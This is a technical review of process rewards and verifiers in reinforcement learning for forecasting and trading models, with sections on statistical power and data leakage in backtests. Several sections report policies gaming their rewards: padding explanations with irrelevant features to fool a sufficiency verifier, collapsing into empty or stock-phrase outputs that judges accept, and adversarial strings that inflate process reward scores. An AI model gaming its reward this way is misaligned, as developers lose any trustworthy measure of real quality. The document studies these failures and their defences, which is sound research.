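Before training DeepForecaster, Chai and colleagues examined 150 research sessions by leading models on 30 live Polymarket questions. They found overstated evidence, illogical arguments and unsupported changes in probability. The models predicted the correct outcome about as often in sessions with these errors as in sessions without them.

This supports their claim that process errors don't show up in outcomes. If flawed and sound reasoning produce correct forecasts equally often, rewarding correct forecasts cannot favour sound reasoning. But removing the flaws would then not improve accuracy either, which is a problem for their remedy. A process reward might still make the explanations more trustworthy, which helps users who have to check them, but that is a different goal from better forecasts.

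The finding is too imprecise to be conclusive, because the 150 sessions share only 30 outcomes. If 15 of the questions had flawed sessions and the other 15 had sound ones, and accuracy were about 70%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 17 percentage points. Comparing sessions on the same question would be more precise, but even 150 fully independent results would leave a standard error of about 7 points. Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a forecast was. If a flawed argument raises a justified 60% forecast to 95% and the event happens, the forecast still counts as correct because it is above 50%.

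Some errors may also have little influence on the forecast. An agent that cites a doubtful article but takes its probability from a market price will be about as accurate as the market. A rubric could improve accuracy through only some of its criteria, such as one that rewards finding a base rate, while the others have no effect. DeepForecaster's gains are consistent with this, but Chai and colleagues did not train versions with individual criteria removed.

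In a larger comparison, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (*WorldReasoner*, 2026) gave six models past questions with access only to articles from before a chosen date. After each event, the team assembled a reference collection of articles that explained the outcome, then measured what share of a forecast's sources appeared in it. The share was nearly the same for correct forecasts (63.7%) and incorrect ones (61.5%) when the models could search but did not have to set out a causal argument.

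When the models also had to build a graph of the events that might cause the outcome, the gap widened to 62.6% versus 48.0%. Good evidence was therefore more closely associated with correct forecasts when the reasoning was explicit. But forecast accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%. Chi and colleagues suggest that models can find relevant events and still fail to turn them into sensible probabilities.

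Hindsight may also explain part of the wider gap. Because the reference collection explains what happened, it probably contains more articles that point towards that outcome. An agent that favoured the correct outcome by luck would tend to cite those articles and appear better informed. DeepForecaster's judge avoids this bias by scoring the research without access to the result. Its scores could therefore be a fairer test of whether better reasoning predicts better Brier scores on the same questions.

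## How process rewards are exploited

A process reward can reduce the effect of luck on training, but it adds the scorer's errors, which do not average out over many results as random variation in outcomes does. A judge that overrates long lists of evidence will do so every time, and a policy can learn to write such lists. Judges and process reward models can therefore have exploitable false positives, just as answer checkers can.

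These errors are hard to detect because there is rarely an answer key for judging reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a task where a program can calculate which reasons are correct.

### Reasons that a program can check

The task is to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests. Because the rules also involve no chance, a program can compute the decision for every request and find which features determined it.

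Suppose a policy blocks anyone without authentication from sending credentials to a public website. When a request has those three features (no authentication, credentials and a public destination), they guarantee a block whatever the other seven features are, and dropping any of the three removes the guarantee. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set a minimal sufficient reason. Their program finds every one by testing combinations of the ten features, of which there are 1,024.

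The policy model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, gets the request, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A program then extracts the features that the explanation cites. Precision, $P$, is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The true reward combines the two:

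$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reward also deducts for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. It measures whether an explanation correctly describes the decision the rules produced. The model makes no decision of its own, so the reward does not test whether a model's written reasoning influenced its decision.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an audit

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven types of flawed verifier, each with a fault that developers might introduce. Before training, they tested the verifiers on explanations of known quality for 60 requests. Some explanations were faithful, and others were incomplete, padded with every feature, or built from irrelevant ones. The selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half.

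They then trained the model for 150 steps with each verifier. They also scored every rollout with the exact reward, but did not use that score in training. The model had already learned from example explanations and began with a true score of 0.731 on policies held out of training. The table gives its final true score on 96 held-out requests, with two scores for each verifier they trained it with twice.

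| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features as cited or not cited | 0.043 | 0.821 |
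| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The judge's selection error comes from a second audit, which used the training policies.

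For a pass-or-fail verifier with independent errors, the selection error equals $(1-J)/2$, so an error of 0.5 means $J = 0$. The outcome-only verifier's error is almost exactly 0.5. Good and bad explanations usually state the same decision, so the verifier cannot tell them apart.

When trained with the outcome-only verifier, the model soon stated the right decision in every rollout. All the advantages in a group were then zero, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues call this starvation. With the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations.

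They call the effect of noise "dilution", which suggests that it only slows learning, but at 15% and 30% noise the model ended below its starting score. The optimiser's settings also mattered. In an earlier set-up with larger, unrestricted updates, a run with 15% noise collapsed to a true score of 0.083.

The remaining verifiers did little or no harm because their errors seldom changed which explanation scored higher. Removing the most influential rule from one policy changed its decision on 10.1% of all requests but produced a selection error of only 0.042. GRPO-style training compares scores within a group, so a verifier can still reinforce the better explanations even if the level of every score is wrong.

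### How padding raised the reward

The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Once they are, citing more features cannot lower the score. For the blocked request with three decisive features, one explanation cites two of them and nothing irrelevant, and another cites all three along with five irrelevant ones.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | True score | Sufficient? |
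|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisive features | 1 | 0.667 | 0.80 | No |
| Three decisive and five irrelevant | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | Yes |

The true reward is higher for the shorter explanation, but the sufficiency verifier scores the padded one higher. If both appear in the same group, training reinforces the padded one, including its irrelevant features, so later explanations cite more features. Those explanations are then more likely to include the decisive features by accident and so receive the full reward.

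By the end of the first run, the sufficiency verifier's average score on held-out requests was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of features cited rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. With the exact reward, it fell to about 3.8. In one late explanation, the model cited eight features of a blocked email, five of them irrelevant. The verifier's score for it was 1.00, and the true score was 0.55.

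The padded explanations averaged 57 words at the end of the first run, down from 65, so a length limit would not have prevented the exploit. Counting the cited features would have revealed it, but only to a developer who already suspected padding.

A judge of investment reasoning could have the same weakness. Trade-R1's three scores measure whether the evidence supports a rationale and the decision. None of them explicitly penalises true but irrelevant facts, so a policy might learn to add many of them. A developer could test for this before training by giving the judge pairs of rationales that differ only in padding or in the omission of contrary evidence. The developer would only need to know which rationale in each pair is worse, not the true value of every rationale, as a full audit would require.

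### What the replication confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software, two base models and several numerical settings. In all ten comparisons, the sufficiency verifier left the model with a lower true score than the exact reward did, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The recall-only verifier was compared with the sufficiency verifier only once, and it did even more harm.

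The size of the effect did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier reduced performance by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with 0.218 in the original ones. Neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference. One weak model's performance barely fell at first, but it fell by 0.087 when the model had more preparatory training. A policy may need some competence before it can exploit this verifier.

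They had also fitted a formula that predicts the damage from the audit:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards differ within the group. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, close to the measured damage of 0.204. This run was among those used to fit $\beta$, which partly explains the agreement. For the first sufficiency run on the new software, the formula predicted 0.311, but the measured damage was 0.084.

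Refitting the formula to the new runs gave coefficients of 0.57 and 0.18. Overrating was again the more harmful error, but how much more harmful is highly uncertain. A developer can therefore use the audit to identify a potentially harmful verifier, but not to predict how much damage it will cause.

Even the exact reward can miss padding in a new setting. When the researchers tested the models on five real public policies, the model trained for sufficiency had the highest average $F_1$, at 0.779, though its lead was within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965, and its precision was still 0.702 because most features were relevant to some reason. A developer who looked only at the average $F_1$ would not have noticed the padding.

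### Judges that accept empty answers

Arunkumar and colleagues found no measurable harm from using a judge. The final true score was 0.865 with the judge, close to the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. But other researchers have seen policies exploit judges severely.

Gupta and Joshi summarise tests in which language models judged responses with no content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are old models, but policies have learned to exploit the same weakness during training. With one susceptible judge, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu trained policies on mathematics problems with a judge that gave pass-or-fail verdicts. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and this behaviour became established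 within about 170 steps.

Rubrics can fail more gradually. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to satisfy lists of medical criteria, and used a panel of stronger models to check the criteria that a weak judge had begun to credit during training. The share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A policy's average rubric score could keep rising through such a period even as a growing share of the new credit was false.

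A stronger judge showed no such trend, but when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge was probably applying the criteria correctly, but the criteria omitted qualities that made the untrained model's answers better, and a more accurate judge cannot correct that omission.

### Exploiting process reward models

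Process reward models have similar weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems using only a process reward model's scores. The scores rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased the responses, so that part of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% could reflect better partial reasoning or exploits that survive rephrasing, and the low accuracy gives little reason to assume better reasoning.

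Tests on ordinary solutions had not revealed this. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the logic, the scores of both process models they tested usually moved by less than 0.1. But ordinary solutions are only a small part of what a policy can write, and training favours any text that scores well, however unusual.

The two models also had different weaknesses. One, Skywork, usually gave a solution a much lower score when the researchers paired it with the wrong question, but the other, a Qwen model, mostly did not. A policy trained on Skywork's scores learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning, while one trained on the Qwen model's scores learned to write very little. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, so a policy can probably keep its score high by making few claims that might be wrong.

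Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The average score given by a small Skywork model rose from 0.237 to 0.954, but the Qwen model's average fell from 0.658 to 0.437. A policy trained with reinforcement learning still learned to exploit the Qwen model, even though this direct attack had failed.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how much such exploitation can reduce accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a process model's scores instead of on correct answers solved 31.2% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0%, compared with 92.3%. The process model gave the smaller model's responses to hard problems an average score of 0.508, while a different process model gave them 0.033. The smaller model had apparently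 learned to write responses that raised the first process model's scores but not the second's.

### Why one judge did no harm

The judge in the access-control study had a much narrower job than the judges that policies exploited. It only listed which of ten features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the reward from that list. A judge that decides whether a whole answer is good can make far more kinds of mistakes. In the access-control study, an empty explanation gets no reward, and padding an explanation with extra features lowers its precision, so padding fails even if the judge identifies every feature correctly.

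The policy could also earn reward legitimately, by dropping irrelevant features to improve on its initial true score of 0.731. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues' small model could hardly ever solve an AIME problem, so changing its style was an easier way to raise its score.

Training was also short, at 150 steps of eight rollouts each, or 1,200 rollouts in total. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which judges were deliberately given eight different biases. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. With a longer run, the policy might have found a weakness in the access-control judge. Arunkumar and colleagues trained with that judge only once, so their result shows that a judge can be harmless but not how often this happens.

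This judge's bias also differed between the audit and training. It scored the audit's prepared explanations 0.067 too low on average, but at the start of training it gave the model's own explanations 0.884 when the true score was 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected hacking because of this overrating, but the judge's low selection error was the better predictor. A developer who follows their advice to prefer verifiers that underrate should also measure the bias on the policy's own outputs.

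### Process models that follow the answer

A process reward should give a sound argument a high score even when its conclusion turns out wrong. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether two process reward models do this. The researchers generated solutions to mathematics and coding problems, checked the final answers automatically, and had human raters assess the steps with the help of software.

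The process reward models' scores correlated much more strongly with correct answers than with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses scored about as well as good solutions, and sound solutions with a wrong final answer scored nearly as badly as solutions that were wrong throughout.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data selected by whether the final answer was correct. That may be part of the explanation, but one of the two models was trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The result also seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained on outcomes agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps. However, the two studies used different models and problems, and Wang and colleagues examined separately the cases where reasoning and answer disagree. Those cases are rare in mathematics, so a process model can rate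 most solutions accurately and still fail on them.

They are common in a market, making up 47.5% of decisions in the earlier example of the trader. A process model trained on profits would learn to recognise reasoning that happened to precede gains in the training period. If technology shares rose for two years, the model might give high scores to any optimistic argument about technology. Using those scores as a reward would bring the luck of those two years back into training, even though the process model would appear to have removed it.

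Developers of a process model for markets could avoid this by training it on assessments made before the results were known, much as DeepForecaster's judge scores research without seeing the outcome. Those assessments would have their own errors, but not ones caused by the luck of one price history.

### Hardening the judge

The most direct defence is to train the judge on the outputs that fool it. Li, Wu and Liu collected such outputs and fine-tuned their judge to reject them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives in ten GRPO runs fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight of the collapses seen without them across two data sets.

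A new search still found short strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A policy with more training could presumably find some of them. Hardening also requires someone to recognise bad outputs, which is easy when the output is an empty answer to a mathematics problem but not when it is a fluent investment rationale that omits the main risk.

Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

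### Using the process model only when every rollout fails

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, limits when the process model can affect training. It uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts. It uses the process model only when every rollout fails, because GRPO alone would get no training signal from that group. Before training, all of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rollouts failed on 45.6% of the problems in the main training set.

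VeriGate then gives each step the sum of the process scores from that step onwards, and normalises these sums across the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick that raises all these sums equally does not change the advantages. Ordinary GRPO also ignores changes that affect every rollout in a group equally. The protection is limited, because a trick that appears in only some rollouts still gives those rollouts an advantage.

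The restriction on when to use the process model accounted for much of the improvement. Adding it to the method that had cut accuracy on GSM8K to 31.2% restored accuracy to 71.0%. VeriGate reached 72.1% with the restriction and 67.7% without it.

Its improvement over ordinary GRPO was modest. For the smaller model, average accuracy across six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8%. Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain of about 20%, but that figure is the mean of the relative gains on each test, and one test contributed about two-thirds of it. A version of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, among other changes, reached 26.6% without a process model.

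VeriGate relies on correct answers being better than wrong ones. In a market, luck alone may explain why some rollouts in a group profit and others lose, but VeriGate would still rely on those outcomes and ignore the process model. It would use the process model only on dates when every rollout lost money. If the reward were the exact return, it would almost never use the process model, because different shares rarely have identical returns.

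### Phasing out the process reward

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried using a process reward only early in training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers, a job that can take dozens of turns. A Gemini model scored every turn, and GRPO added half of the normalised score to the advantage from the finished work. In another run, they reduced this weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

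| Training | Overall score | Score on fine editing | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and constant process reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and phased-out process reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

When the process reward had a constant weight, the model learned to inspect more frames, reason at greater length and correct itself more often. These are usually useful behaviors, but the model averaged 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often reached its limit before delivering anything. The process reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. Phasing out the process reward preserved much of the early benefit and prevented most of the unfinished attempts.

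Two details of the experiment weaken the case for phasing out the process reward. Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule after seeing when the constant reward began to do harm, which a developer with a new task would not know in advance. The largest gain was on fine editing, the only one of the four tasks whose outcome score came entirely from language-model judgements. The process and outcome judges for that task were different Gemini models, so they may share preferences. On the three tasks with at least some exact checking, phasing out the process reward averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training.

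Phasing out the process reward also assumes that the outcome is a reliable training signal for the rest of training. A stock-picking policy would then learn from returns alone, which is how Trade-R1's return-only model came to make unsupported claims. The early process training might give the policy better habits, but nothing in the later reward would preserve them.

### Withholding credit from bad processes

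Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2-Preview Team describes a more limited use of process scores in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work. The model learns by completing long tasks with software tools. If an attempt gets a positive advantage $A$, the method multiplies it by a weight $w$ between −1 and 1 for each part of the attempt. If the advantage is zero or negative, the method leaves it unchanged:

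$$\tilde A = \begin{cases} wA & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A successful attempt may include a malformed tool call or repeat a failed action several times. Lowering $w$ for those parts stops training from reinforcing them just because the attempt succeeded. The team penalizes only errors that have a definite test, which leaves the policy little to exploit. They do not report a comparison with and without this rule, so its effect on performance is unknown.

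The rule is useful for noisy rewards because a high process score can preserve the credit from a good outcome but can't turn a bad outcome into a positive advantage. If a policy learns to game the process check completely, training reverts to ordinary outcome rewards. An added process score, by contrast, can reward a policy for looking careful even when its attempt fails.

In the earlier trader example, good decisions make a profit 55% of the time and bad ones 50%. If half of the decisions are good, GRPO gives good decisions an average advantage of +0.05 and bad ones −0.05. With a perfect process check that sets $w$ to zero for every bad decision, lucky profits would no longer count in favour of bad decisions, and their average advantage would fall to −0.53. Good decisions would stay at +0.05, so the rule would widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.58.

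The rule does not help good decisions that lose money, which still receive an advantage of about −1.05. The average advantage over all decisions also becomes negative, at about −0.24, so training mostly pushes the policy away from what it has tried, which could make learning unstable. A perfect check is also unrealistic. A program can detect an invalid tool call, but identifying a bad investment decision requires a judge, and a judge that wrongly flags an unfamiliar but sound argument would teach the policy to avoid such arguments.

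## Testing whether a remedy works

A remedy can stop one form of reward hacking while the policy learns another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies exploited ordinary language-model judges of every size. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed harder to exploit, but the policies trained with them had learned to fool the separate "gold" judge used to measure true quality. Their outputs also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the remedy worked.

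To show that hacking fell, a study has to show that the true reward rose. It has to do this with data and measures that training could not influence. In a market, estimating the true reward well takes far more data than most studies have.

### How long a trading test must run

Suppose a remedy gives a policy a real edge of 0.2% per trade, and returns have a standard deviation of 8%. The average of $n$ independent trades has a standard error of $8\%/\sqrt{n}$. The edge is significant at the usual 5% level if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which requires

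$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 8}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}100.$$

A study of that size would fail to detect the edge about half the time, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Detecting the edge with 80% probability takes about 12,500 trades. Real trades are also rarely independent, because shares bought on the same day tend to rise and fall together, and a ten-day position overlaps with one opened the next day.

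The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{\text{years}}$. Sun and colleagues tested Trade-R1 for four months, so each of its Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1.7. The gated reward's Sharpe ratio was higher than the return-only reward's by 0.24 on US shares and by 0.008 on Chinese shares.

Comparing two policies over the same dates cancels some of the luck. If their daily returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is $1.73 \times \sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.9)}$, or about 0.77. The US difference of 0.24 is less than a third of that, and it would take about 13 years of trading to become significant.

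More random seeds cannot solve this, because Trade-R1's five training runs per version all traded at the same prices. On Chinese shares, the gated model's Sharpe ratio had a standard deviation between runs of only 0.08. Let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation that comes from the market history and $\sigma_s$ the one that comes from the seed. The average of $k$ runs then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_s^2/k}.$$

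With $\sigma_h$ = 1.73 and $\sigma_s$ = 0.08, the result is 1.73 whether there are five runs or five thousand. Only more market history can reduce the $\sigma_h$ term.

A study with a single seed can rank models incorrectly. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six language models as trading agents on three periods of US stock-market history, in 91 runs. Two runs that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each could easily have put them in the wrong order.

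Wang also estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. The typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so a one-year test can reliably distinguish only a very large alpha from zero. An alpha of 2% a year, which most fund managers would consider good, would take about 50 years of data to become statistically significant.

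Forecasting studies can collect results faster, since hundreds of unrelated questions may be settled in a month. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a Brier score difference of 0.011 was just barely significant with 1,265 questions. Chai and colleagues tested DeepForecaster on 126 Polymarket questions, all from a single week. If score differences between forecasters vary as much from question to question in both studies, the standard error with 126 questions is between 0.014 and 0.018. Rubric training with PPO improved the Polymarket score by 0.015, about one standard error.

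### The best of many backtests

Developers usually backtest several combinations of reward, judge and training length, then report the version that did best. Even if none of the versions has any skill, the best result will look good, and it will look better the more versions they try.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by estimating the best Sharpe ratio that $N$ strategies without skill would produce by chance:

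$$SR_0 = s\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies, $\gamma$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the reported ratio, $SR$, exceeds $SR_0$ instead of zero. For normally distributed returns it is approximately

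$$DSR \approx \Phi\!\left((SR - SR_0)\sqrt{\text{years}}\right).$$

The full version also adjusts for skewed returns and extreme losses.

Suppose a developer tests 100 independent strategies on one year of data, and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 3. If none has any skill, $s$ is about 1 and $SR_0$ is about 2.5. The best ratio is three standard errors above zero, which a single unskilled strategy would reach by chance about once in 700 attempts. But its deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.47), about 0.68, well below the usual threshold of 0.95. A direct calculation is more lenient but leads to the same conclusion, because the chance that at least one of 100 unskilled strategies reaches 3 is about 13%.

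Short tests make the problem worse. Over four months, the best of ten unskilled strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7. Versions of one policy tend to buy similar shares, so ten of them amount to fewer than ten independent strategies. But a reader can't make any correction unless the developer reports how many versions there were.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues divide the historical record into equal blocks, say 16, and consider every way of choosing half of them, which gives 12,870 combinations. For each combination, they find the strategy that did best on the chosen blocks and check its rank on the others. The probability of overfitting is the share of combinations in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other blocks. If this is near 50%, choosing the best backtest works no better than choosing at random.

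For a trained policy, every block must come from dates outside the training data. Otherwise, a policy that memorised the entire record would win on both halves and appear sound. Neither method can detect an error that affects the whole test period, such as a backtester that understates trading costs.

Forecasters can also improve their chance of coming first without forecasting any better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about US politics whose answers mostly depend on a toss-up election, so that a thousand of them contain little more information than one. A forecaster who assumes that one side will win and answers every question accordingly has a 50% chance of an excellent score. An honest forecaster does better on average but is less likely to top the ranking.

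### Models that remember the test period

Twenty years of data would cut the standard error of a Sharpe ratio to about 0.22, but a language model's training text probably covers most of those years. Sun and colleagues kept their test short for this reason. Researchers call it leakage when information from after the decision date reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes leakage through the model's parameters from leakage through the data it receives, and notes that cleaning the data does not prevent leakage through the parameters.

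Wang measured what GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, and it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not significantly different from zero.

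In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such knowledge inflates profits. They ran five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, on a period in 2021 that the model could have read about and on one in late 2024, after its training cutoff. The Nasdaq-100 index of large US companies rose about 13% in both periods. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower.

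Memory probably explains part of this drop, but the comparison can't show how much. Two periods with the same index return can differ in which shares rose and how predictable those rises were. A six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. The five agents also shared one model and the same two periods, so their results are far from independent.

Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing news events or replacing prices with random ones, and found that 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. An agent that relied on memory would behave like this, but so would one that nearly always output "buy".

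Li and colleagues' most relevant result for reinforcement learning comes from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022. The Qwen model's accuracy on dates within that period rose from 52% to 72%. Its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth, because training had made it memorize one market and lose some general ability.

Point-in-time models allow a better comparison, because their developers train a separate version for each date, using only text that existed by then. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares trading signals from such models with signals from versions that had seen later text. Its own model had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 without later text and 3.65 with it. The figures were 3.37 and 3.52 for another model family, and 0.86 and 1.46 for a fine-tuned version of that family. Later text therefore accounted for between 4% and 41% of the higher ratios.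 A fourth model showed no advantage from later text.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and Malamud, 2026) likewise found that portfolios based on models trained only on data up to a given date did nearly as well as those based on models trained without that limit. These effects are smaller than the drop in *Profit Mirage*, perhaps because smaller models memorise less, or because the 2024 market was harder for other reasons.

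A developer could start reinforcement learning from a dated model, train it on the years before its cutoff and test it on the years after. Repeating this with a series of cutoffs would provide separate market histories, which extra seeds cannot. The main drawback is that dated models tend to be weaker than ordinary ones, so a remedy that works on them may not work on a stronger policy. Larger dated models are becoming available, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) lists a commercial one with more than 500 billion parameters.

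Tests for memory also need enough data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examined models that interpret central-bank statements and found too few varied outcomes within a year to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters.

### Future information in the news and the questions

The data given to a model can reveal future information even if its parameters do not. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest released each headline at its actual time of publication and traded at the next opening price. The apparent profit came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first backtest had let the rule trade on at that day's closing price.

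To find such errors, Wang replaces all prices and news after a chosen moment with random data and replays the run. Everything the agent saw up to that moment should stay the same. This check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen moments fell on days when the agent made decisions. With moments at fixed intervals, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. *Agentic Trading* found that only 50 of 80 published trading systems reported even the basic precaution of keeping their training and test periods in the right order.

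Search engines can similarly leak later information into forecasting tests, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to the months before it won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize. One result, supposedly from January 2024, mentioned the prize. The ranking of results can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

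A question's presence in a test set can also reveal its answer. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, and a researcher includes it in a 2025 test because the answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another had been settled early in this way. In a third, where a model had written the questions from news reports, simple classifiers could answer more than 80% correctly.

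*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* guarded against these problems by testing only on questions that were originally due to close before the researchers assembled the data. The researchers also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose news articles contained later information. They applied these extra checks only to the test set. Leaks in training data can cause a different problem by rewarding a policy for finding the answer in a misdated article. The policy would then get a disappointing score on a clean test, and the cause would not be clear from the score.

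### Live forecasting tests

The surest protection against leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench does this continuously and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported the July 2026 standings in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

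Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a live contest between its professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was far from a significant difference. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

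There are two reasons for caution about the ForecastBench comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences between their questions and the current ones. Early rankings can also change. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

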